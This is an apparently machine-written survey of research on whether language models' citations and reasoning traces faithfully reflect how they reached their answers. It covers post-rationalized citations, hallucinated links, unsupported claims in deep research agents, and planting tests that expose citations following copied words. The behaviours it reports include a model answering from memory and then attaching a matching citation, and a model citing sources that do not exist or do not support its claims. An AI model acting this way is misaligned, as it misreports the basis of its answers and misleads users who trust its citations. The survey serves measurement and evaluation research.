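# Measuring the faithfulness of language model reasoning to the evidence it cites

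## What it means for reasoning to be faithful to its evidence

A language model's citations and reasoning steps give readers an account of where its answer came from. That account is faithful if the cited passages and the steps actually shaped the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches passages relevant to a question, and the model reads them and writes an answer with citations. Many models first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that leads up to the answer. The account can be unfaithful because a model also retains a lot of information from its training (its model memory), so it can answer from memory and attach a fitting citation afterwards. Researchers try to determine whether an answer came from the cited evidence or from memory, and to train models whose accounts are faithful.

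### One question and four citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model already has the answer in its memory, and in each of four cases it writes that Berlin is the capital and adds a citation. In the first three cases, the search returns one passage that gives Berlin as the capital and another that says Bonn no longer is. If the model takes the answer from the Berlin passage and cites that passage, the citation is faithful. If it instead cites the Bonn passage, which helped it reach the answer but does not contain the claim, it has cited related context. In the third case, the model answers from memory, then looks for a passage that agrees and cites the Berlin one. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and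 the citation is correct but unfaithful. In the fourth case, the search returns only a passage that gives Bonn as the capital and the one about Bonn's lost status, neither of which mentions Berlin. The model still writes "Berlin" and cites a passage that does not support it, so the citation is incorrect.

A faithful citation and a post-rationalized one look identical to a reader, who finds the claim in the cited passage either way. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how little the presence of a citation reveals about where a claim came from. They replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false variant, asked the question again, and counted an answer as coming from memory if the model repeated the original fact. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four largest of the six models they tested,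 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation, within a few percentage points of the rate for claims taken from the passages.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests how this can happen in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Van Dort and Heuss ran each question once with a supporting passage and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and recorded when the model's preference for opening a citation bracket changed. An early signal that the same name occurs in both passage and question had a considerable effect on this preference. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. They studied only one small model and short factual questions built on one sentence template, so their results are better evidence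 that the two processes can separate than that they usually do.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited passage was in the model's context, supports the claim, and causally affected the claim. They distinguish the claim from the words the citation marker is attached to, which had a median length of four tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answers they studied. For example, a passage about Berlin's night-life contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't support the claim that Berlin is the capital. Citing a passage that is only related to the claim fails the support condition, and adding a citation after the model has already arrived at the claim (post-rationalization) fails the causal condition.

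Causation is hard to observe, so Wallat and colleagues also derive two necessary conditions for faithfulness that experimenters can use. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one by another route, such as a different passage or memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations, provided the answer stays the same. A citation that violates either condition is unfaithful, but satisfying both does not prove that it is faithful. Their experiment uses the second condition. They left the first to future work because a model whose answer doesn't change may have cited the original passage faithfully and then switched to another route, and an experimenter can't observe which route it took.

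Abbas and colleagues deal with this by convention. If the answer stays the same after the edit, they label the original claim as one from memory. This makes the test usable on thousands of answers, but their robustness check shows that the label depends partly on the size of the edit. When they moved a date by two to five years, the Qwen2.5-7B model kept its original answer in 4.6% of the classifiable cases. The figure rose to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The test is meant to diagnose the original answers, which the model gave before any edit, so the size of the edit could not have affected them. Such an edit therefore partly measures how a model reacts to an implausible document.

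### Correct, faithful and convincing

The Berlin cases yield three different scores. Answer accuracy, the share of final answers that match the reference answer, is four out of four. Citation correctness, the share of citations whose passage supports the accompanying claim, is two out of four. Citation faithfulness, the share whose passage also helped cause the claim, is one out of four. *ProvenAI* (2026), a method for tracing evidence in generated answers, also uses three separate checks. It compares the answer with a reference, compares the titles of the cited documents with those the dataset lists as supporting, and removes documents from the context to see whether the answer or its citations change.

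Earlier work on cited answers often used "answer faithfulness" to mean what Wallat and colleagues call citation correctness, so a paper can report a gain in faithfulness after measuring only whether the cited sources support the answer.

The stricter sense comes from research on explaining model predictions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. The paper describes a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on a reason that played no part in the forecast, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case.

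Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when they saw highlighted content words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

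Jacovi and Goldberg's notion of faithfulness differs slightly from Wallat and colleagues' definition. If a model cites the Bonn passage because the passage helped it, the citation is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, since it gives a true account of the model's process. Wallat and colleagues reject the citation because the passage does not support the claim. Post-rationalization is unfaithful by both standards, which is why most of the research focuses on it.

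Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness was unproductive. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. They asked instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The studies of citations and traces mostly follow them, at least to the extent of reporting rates.

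### From evidence to trace to answer

A reasoning trace puts a further stage between the documents and the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write reasoning as

T, A = M(x, C)

where the model M receives a prompt x and a context C and produces a trace T and an answer A. The notation leaves open what depends on what. Ideally the documents in C shape T and T shapes A, but A could equally depend on C directly, or on information stored in M, with T as decoration.

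*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) turns the ideal into three requirements. Here, P is the model's entire input, including documents.

- Sufficiency: H(A | T) is low. Someone who has read the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | T) is close to zero. Given the trace, the input adds almost no further information about the answer, so nothing relevant has slipped past the trace.
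- Necessity: A depends causally on T. Changing the trace changes the answer.

The three requirements are logically independent. For example, the content of a trace can determine the answer even when the model answered directly from the prompt. Necessity is the only requirement that readers can't check from transcripts alone, because testing it requires intervening on the trace.

These three requirements concern the link between the trace and the answer. When a question is about documents, a trace can meet all three even if it draws on the model's memory and ignores the passages. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might write "Berlin has been the capital since reunification" from memory, and then answer "Berlin" because of that sentence. A separate test is therefore needed to check whether the trace depends on the evidence.

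*Beyond Correctness* (2025) defines faithfulness for search agents, which are models trained to issue their own search queries, read the results and then answer. The reasoning after a search is faithful if it validly summarizes, combines or draws deductions from the results just returned. The final answer is faithful if the last block of reasoning entails it. A third definition covers the step from a thought to the next query. These definitions describe relations between texts, which makes them convenient to score, but they establish support and not causation, so a trace that rationalizes an answer after the fact could satisfy all three.

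The two links can also fail separately. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) edited the supporting passages for a question so that they pointed to a different answer, and had a model write one trace from each version. They then paired each trace with the other version of the evidence and asked for an answer. The model either continued from the trace as its own thinking or received the trace and then the evidence in a fresh request. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two passages, gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24.0% of conflicts when it continued its own thinking and in 78.0% when it got a fresh request. When trace and evidence agreed, removing the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements. By the deletion test, the model depended on its trace equally in both, but when it continued its own thinking, that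 dependence mostly led it to repeat a conclusion that the current evidence contradicted.

Checking only final answers misses much unfaithful reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels individual reasoning steps, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model inserted a remembered fact that happened to match the reference answer. In other cases, it made errors and corrected itself later, but the errors remained in the trace.

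A trace can also be faithful and wrong. If the only retrieved passage gives Bonn as the capital, and the model reasons from that passage to "Bonn", then the evidence shaped the trace and the trace shaped the answer, but the answer is false because the passage is wrong. A faithful trace can also contain bad reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses "validity" for whether the steps of a trace are sound and "faithfulness" for whether the model relied on them. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also separate the two. Under them, a trace with factual errors can be faithful if it records flawed but genuine reasoning, and having no factual errors doesn't make a trace faithful. A measure that penalizes wrong answers will therefore misjudge some faithful traces, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg wanted human-provided reference answers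 kept out of the evaluation.

### Terms from training

Most attempts to make models depend on their evidence use a few standard training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example outputs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes several methods by the weight each gives to a training example, and in supervised fine-tuning that weight is always one. The model learns whatever the examples contain, including any citations that someone added after reaching the answer. Distillation is a variant in which a stronger model writes the examples for a weaker one. The weaker model learns to produce similar reasoning traces, but the text may not play the same part in reaching the answer.

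Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one in each pair. For a question about the capital of Germany, both outputs might give the same answer, with one citing the Berlin passage and the other citing the passage on night-life. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used version that trains on such pairs with a simple loss function and without reinforcement learning.

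In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a program or a second model gives each a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward scores the individual steps. The best-known example of the outcome-only approach is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training it on mathematics, code and logic "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself". A second reward of equal weight depended on whether the reasoning trace was enclosed in the right tags, regardless of its content. During training, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which partly explains why the approach spread.

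DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced. The model writes a group of n answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward r. Training then computes an advantage for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Training makes answers that score above the group average (positive advantage) more likely and answers that score below it (negative advantage) less likely. Two other terms in the objective limit how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy of itself.

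Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about Germany, with a reward of 1 for "Berlin" and 0 for anything else. One answer takes "Berlin" from the passage and cites it. Another recalls "Berlin" and attaches the same citation. The other two answers are "Bonn". The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The faithful answer and the post-rationalized one are therefore reinforced equally. In the outcome-only version of GRPO, every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage, including the tokens in the trace and the citation marker, whether or not they contributed to the result.

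The figure of 0.5 uses the standard deviation formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers. Conventions differ, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and dividing by one less would change the advantages to about ±0.87. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also produces large advantages on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their spread is small. In a group of sixteen, the size DeepSeek-AI used, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.9.

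If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the spread is zero and so is every advantage. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Under an outcome-only reward, the advantages are therefore all zero for a question that the model always answers correctly from memory, regardless of how its answers used the passages.

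## Checking whether cited passages support the claims

The most common test of a cited answer measures citation correctness. An evaluator splits the answer into claims, and a judge decides whether the passages cited for each claim support it. The judge can be a person, an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one text supports another) or a model judge (a language model prompted to grade the output). The score is the average of the verdicts. The test needs only the finished answer and its sources, so outsiders can run it on commercial products whose internals they cannot see.

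Each step involves choices that change the score. If a sentence contains two facts and its citation supports only one, an evaluator who scores whole sentences records a failure, but one who splits the sentence into two claims records one success and one failure. Evaluators also differ on how to treat sentences without their own citation. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and a single citation at the end. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) scored each sentence by its own citations, so the first three would fail automatically. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applied such a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, so the source would have to support each of the four.

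### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark whose two citation scores later studies still use. Models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions with lists as answers) and ELI5 (mostly how and why questions from Reddit). The models cited 100-word passages, and an entailment model called TRUE was used to check whether those passages supported the statements citing them. Let φ(p, s) be 1 if TRUE classifies text p as supporting statement s, and 0 otherwise.

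- Citation recall: a statement scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all its cited passages joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0.
- Citation precision: a citation c scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the statement's other cited passages, s) = 1. In other words, c does not support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without c.

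The recall of an answer is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Here is an invented answer with three claims and four citations, to passages A to D:

| Claim | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A, which gives Berlin as the capital | 1 | A: 1 |
| In 1991 parliament voted to move there from Bonn. | B, which reports the vote, and C, which describes Bonn's museums | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
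| Berlin has about 3.7 million inhabitants. | D, which describes Berlin's night-life | 0 | D: 0 |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. Passage C scores 0 because B supports the claim without it. The third claim is true, but it counts as unsupported because D doesn't give the population.

The precision rule credits passages that support a claim only in combination. If B gave the date of the vote and C its subject, neither would be enough alone, but removing either would leave the claim unsupported, so both would score 1 and precision would rise to 75%. The rule handles partial support less well. If B supported the whole claim and C confirmed only the date, C would count as irrelevant, whereas the human annotators could mark it as partially supporting and give it credit. This is one reason TRUE matched human judgements less often on precision (77.6%) than on recall (85.1%).

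Gao and colleagues also generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the ASQA answers that people also judged, automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. About half of the gain was an artefact of selecting answers by their automatic score. This matters when developers use support scores as training rewards. Copying can also inflate the scores. An answer that repeated the top retrieved passage and cited it scored almost perfectly on citations.

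### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A model can write citation markers as it composes an answer, or a separate step can attach them to a finished text. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each kind, nearly all of them using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored citations against a reference list for each question. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response, and their "correctness" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They highlight these results:

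| Dataset | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues see a trade-off between coverage and precision. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, because it covers more sources, and citing while writing where precision is critical. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from FEVER, and those figures are hard to reconcile. The paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same way, and with a recall of 27%, the harmonic mean of precision and recall could not exceed 43% even if precision were perfect. On the other three datasets, citing afterwards gave higher coverage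 with little or no loss of correctness.

Retrieval made a larger difference than the timing of citations. When the models that cited while writing used a search system instead of a prompt alone, their correctness on FEVER rose from 27% to 77%, and their coverage on LongBench-Cite rose from 11% to 58%. Two university library staff also rated 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. In their ratings, the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing.

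These methods differ not only in when they cite but also in the text they produce or start from. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison on ALCE, in which the answers stayed the same. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote answers with citations. After those citations were removed, a much smaller model, Granite-3.2-8B with an adapter trained for citing, added new ones. Recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%, and precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%. Answers from Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Citing afterwards was therefore more selective here, the opposite of what Saxena and colleagues report. How freely a system cites probably depends more on the citing model than on when it cites.

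The timing of a citation doesn't determine whether it is faithful either. A second model that adds citations afterward has no record of which passages the first model used, although it may happen to pick the right ones. A model that cites as it writes can still post-rationalize, citing a passage that supports its answer but that it didn't use to reach that answer.

### References that do not exist

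A citation can fail because its source does not exist. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links cited by eight models with ordinary web search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long cited report. The links came from the systems' outputs on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. Rao and colleagues requested each web address and looked up the failures in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a failed address as stale if the archive had a copy,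 because the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

The share of hallucinated addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%, and another 6.6% of its addresses were stale, which suggests that it retrieved real pages from an outdated index. For four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4.1, every failed address was hallucinated. The counts listed for the ten systems total 23,269 addresses, fewer than half of the 53,090 in the paper's abstract. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages that blocked their checker as failures. However, a real page that the archive never captured also counts as hallucinated, so some rates could be too high.

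They also tested three newer models on 168,021 addresses from answers to expert questions in 32 fields. The share that failed for either reason was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix, because a program can detect them without understanding the claim. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a link checker and let them revise their citations on 435 questions. The share of confirmed failures fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the final links, but in a sample of 600 of these, 89% either worked or led to pages that block automated visitors.

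### Real sources that do not support the claim

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an early version of SourceCheckup, which generates medical questions, splits each response into statements and has a model judge compare them with the response's sources. In this version the judge was GPT-4, which agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another. The piece also gives two examples of errors that a link checker would miss. GPT-4 with web search wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but cited a source that had found the opposite. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, in which the current runs one way, but cited a source that covered only biphasic ones, in which it runs both ways.

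Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. The published version covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses had at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random at that rate, about half of two-statement responses would be fully supported, but only 17% of five-statement ones. Unless the responses were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them.

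A statement can lack support because none of the sources contains it, or because the answer cites the wrong one. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, separated the two by checking every statement against every source the system listed, whether or not the statement cited it. They put 303 questions to nine public systems, with 168 questions on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. Their citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of all the supporting links between statements and sources that the answer actually cites. These are the results for the deep research agents, and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, as of 27 August 2025:

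| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements with no supporting source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

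The two GPT-5 rows differ by almost 48 points in citation accuracy, so the system around a model can greatly affect the result. The smaller differences deserve less weight because the model judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 test cases, and because the paper's discussion gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its results table.

Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and about 3.5 of the citations were accurate. Only about seven of the statements were relevant to the question, and 2.5% of seven is well under one supported statement per answer. Perhaps most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, which the last column excludes.

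In a later audit, published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models inside their own research agent, so the results apply to the models and not to the companies' products. On 130 questions, they scored separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The leading models' links usually worked and led to pages on the right topic. For GPT-5.4, all the links worked and 93.7% of the pages were on topic, but only 47.7% supported the claim. Support was highest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 76.8%, compared with 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini.

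Onweller and colleagues found that letting models search more lowered their support scores. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. They attribute the decline to information overload. Their scoring may also explain part of it, because they checked each claim against one source at a time. If a claim combines facts from two pages, neither page supports all of it, so both citations fail. Reports that draw on more pages probably contain more claims of this kind. ALCE would count the two pages together as support.

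Support can also fall while answer accuracy rises. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis of the AI answers that Google places above its search results. Oumi, an AI company, ran factual questions from the dataset SimpleQA through Google Search in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote these answers, and again in early 2026, when Gemini 3 did. On the 158 questions it could compare, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. In a larger sample of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

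Oumi, which sells tools for building claim-checking models, used one of its own models to judge support. Staff checked that model by hand on a sample of 25 accurate answers and found few errors. Google objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and contains mistakes. More seriously for the support figures, Oumi compared each answer only with the text fragments that its citations pointed to. Gemini may have used other text on the same pages, so some of the "unsupported" claims may have been supported there.

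A model can also get a low support score without making its claims up. In many deep research systems, one agent summarizes web pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's output with its input in three open-source systems on 20 questions. They call an error a hallucination if the agent's input does not support the sentence. The other errors are citation errors, in which the agent relied on input that had no citation, left out the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed.

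Hirsch and colleagues found that the orchestrator in Nvidia's AI-Q introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, its input supported the claim, but a citation was missing or incomplete. Agents that summarized one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. AI-Q's search agent, which summarized all the results for a query together, made mistakes in 62.0%. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it raw snippets instead of the written notes together raised citation recall by five points. The researchers' automatic labels matched human ones on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the split between error types is approximate.

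### Citations and readers' trust

Few readers check citations themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (AAAI 2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people in March 2024 and had each ask a chatbot ten questions. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote the answers, and the study's website cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations with each answer and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Some participants got "valid" citations, which were the top Google results for the answer's text. Others got random ones, taken from other participants' questions.

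Ding and colleagues report that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. Trust rose even when the citations were random, but by much less. In their regression, valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. The regression treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. Ratings by the same person tend to be similar, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

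Citations appeared only as numerals, so participants had to hover over one to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. An irrelevant citation therefore seems to raise trust mainly among people who don't look at it, although those who looked may have been more sceptical from the start. A web address can also reveal an obvious mismatch, but not that a page on the right topic fails to support the claim, which was the usual failure among the leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested.

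### Supported claims that come from memory

Post-rationalized citations can pass the support test, as one of Gao and colleagues' baselines shows. ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) answered the questions from memory, without seeing any passages. A retrieval system then searched the top 100 passages for the best match to each statement and attached it as a citation. The share of statements that passed the recall test was 26.7% on ASQA, 15.5% on ELI5 and 10.0% on QAMPARI.

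When the same model had five passages in its input, its recall on ASQA was 73.6%. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that the answers from memory were often correct but resembled none of the retrieved passages, which made it hard to find a citation for them. A better matching system would raise the score without changing where any claim came from, so the gap doesn't establish that support scores can detect answers from memory. Accuracy was similar in both settings, with the answers containing 38.3% of the reference answers without passages and 40.4% with them.

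The test can also wrongly fail a claim that came from the evidence. This happens when AI-Q's orchestrator takes a claim from its notes but drops the citation.

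## Planting a claim's words in a passage the model did not cite

Post-rationalized citations can pass a support check, so the planting test looks for them by changing the input. An experimenter asks a question, gets a cited answer, and copies a few words of one claim to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it. The experimenter then asks again, leaving the originally cited passage in the input. If the model makes the same claim but now cites the altered passage, the citation has followed the copied words.

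The test uses Wallat and colleagues' condition that irrelevant additions should not change the citations of an unchanged answer. A passage on another subject still seems irrelevant when a name from the answer is added to the end. It is less clearly irrelevant when the added words come close to stating the claim, and this is the main point of dispute about the test.

### The experiment on Command R+

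Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They used NaturalQuestions, a set of real user questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each question. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases, and on average it cited three of the five passages for each phrase.

In one example, the model answered "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited two passages. Wallat and colleagues then added a sixth passage, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the words "Carl Weathers" at the end. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside the original two.

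The researchers planted phrases in three kinds of passage. The first kind was random passages retrieved in searches for other questions. The other two kinds came from the original five passages. Command R+ predicts which passages are relevant before it answers, so the second kind was passages it had predicted were relevant but did not cite. The third kind was passages it had cited, but for a different phrase.

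| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase recurs in the new answer | Altered passage cited for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates leave out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the phrase did not recur, because those cases had no new citation to compare with the old one. If they were included and counted as citations that did not move, the rates would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

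The paper's abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *CUE-R* (2026), a method for evaluating retrieval-augmented generation, repeats that description. The paper's conclusion more accurately gives 57% as a share of the insertions. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be lower, because a model that did read "Carl Weathers" in the two passages it cited might still add a third citation when the name turns up elsewhere. It could also be higher, because a model that answered from memory and picked its citation afterwards might keep that citation if the original passage still matches the claim better than the altered one does.

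Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages were enough to produce the claims. They took the cases in which the model had cited the altered passage and asked the question again with only that passage in the input. The model produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases. When given one or all of the originally cited passages instead, it did so in 30% to 41% of cases, based on the counts in the paper's chart (the upper figure in the text is 43%). They conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim. The gap supports this, but they had expected the original passages to do much better and the altered ones to score close to zero. They didn't run the questions without any passages, so it's unclear how often the model took the phrase from the altered passage rather than from memory.

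### A control without the planted words

A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words, and Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for this. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt told it to answer only from five numbered passages, end each sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer.

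Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most characters from each cited sentence and added them to the end of another passage. They then found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original sentence and checked whether it cited the altered passage. They kept every case, even those where the planted words did not recur.

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, which came from the article on Ledger and described the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model then gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead.

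To isolate the effect of the planted words, they subtract the control rate from the planted rate and call the result the attributable rate:

Attr = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term depends on which passage receives the words:

- **An uncited passage from the original five.** This is the main measure. Taking the words out restores the original input exactly. The model always picks the most probable next token, so it writes its original answer again, and Khan and Bhuyan chose the passage because that answer did not cite it. The control rate is therefore zero by construction. They checked this on the records of the two variants that only add words, and 6 of 10,720 scored above zero, all because an answer contained the same sentence twice.
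- **A passage that the answer cited for a different sentence.** If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100% by construction, because the original answer always cited the passage.
- **A passage from another question, swapped in for an uncited one.** The input now differs from the original even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan had to run the control. The models cited the foreign passage in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

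The second variant shows that a high raw rate can be mistaken for extreme post-rationalization. The base model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, but the control rate was 100%, so citations of that passage had fallen by 10 to 21 points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, the control rate was almost zero and the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also looked only at citations for the same phrase, so the 100% control rate does not undermine their figure of 55%.

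These are the base model's attributable rates on four sets of questions. The first three use passages from Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses web pages.

| Dataset | Words planted in an uncited passage | Words planted in a foreign passage |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

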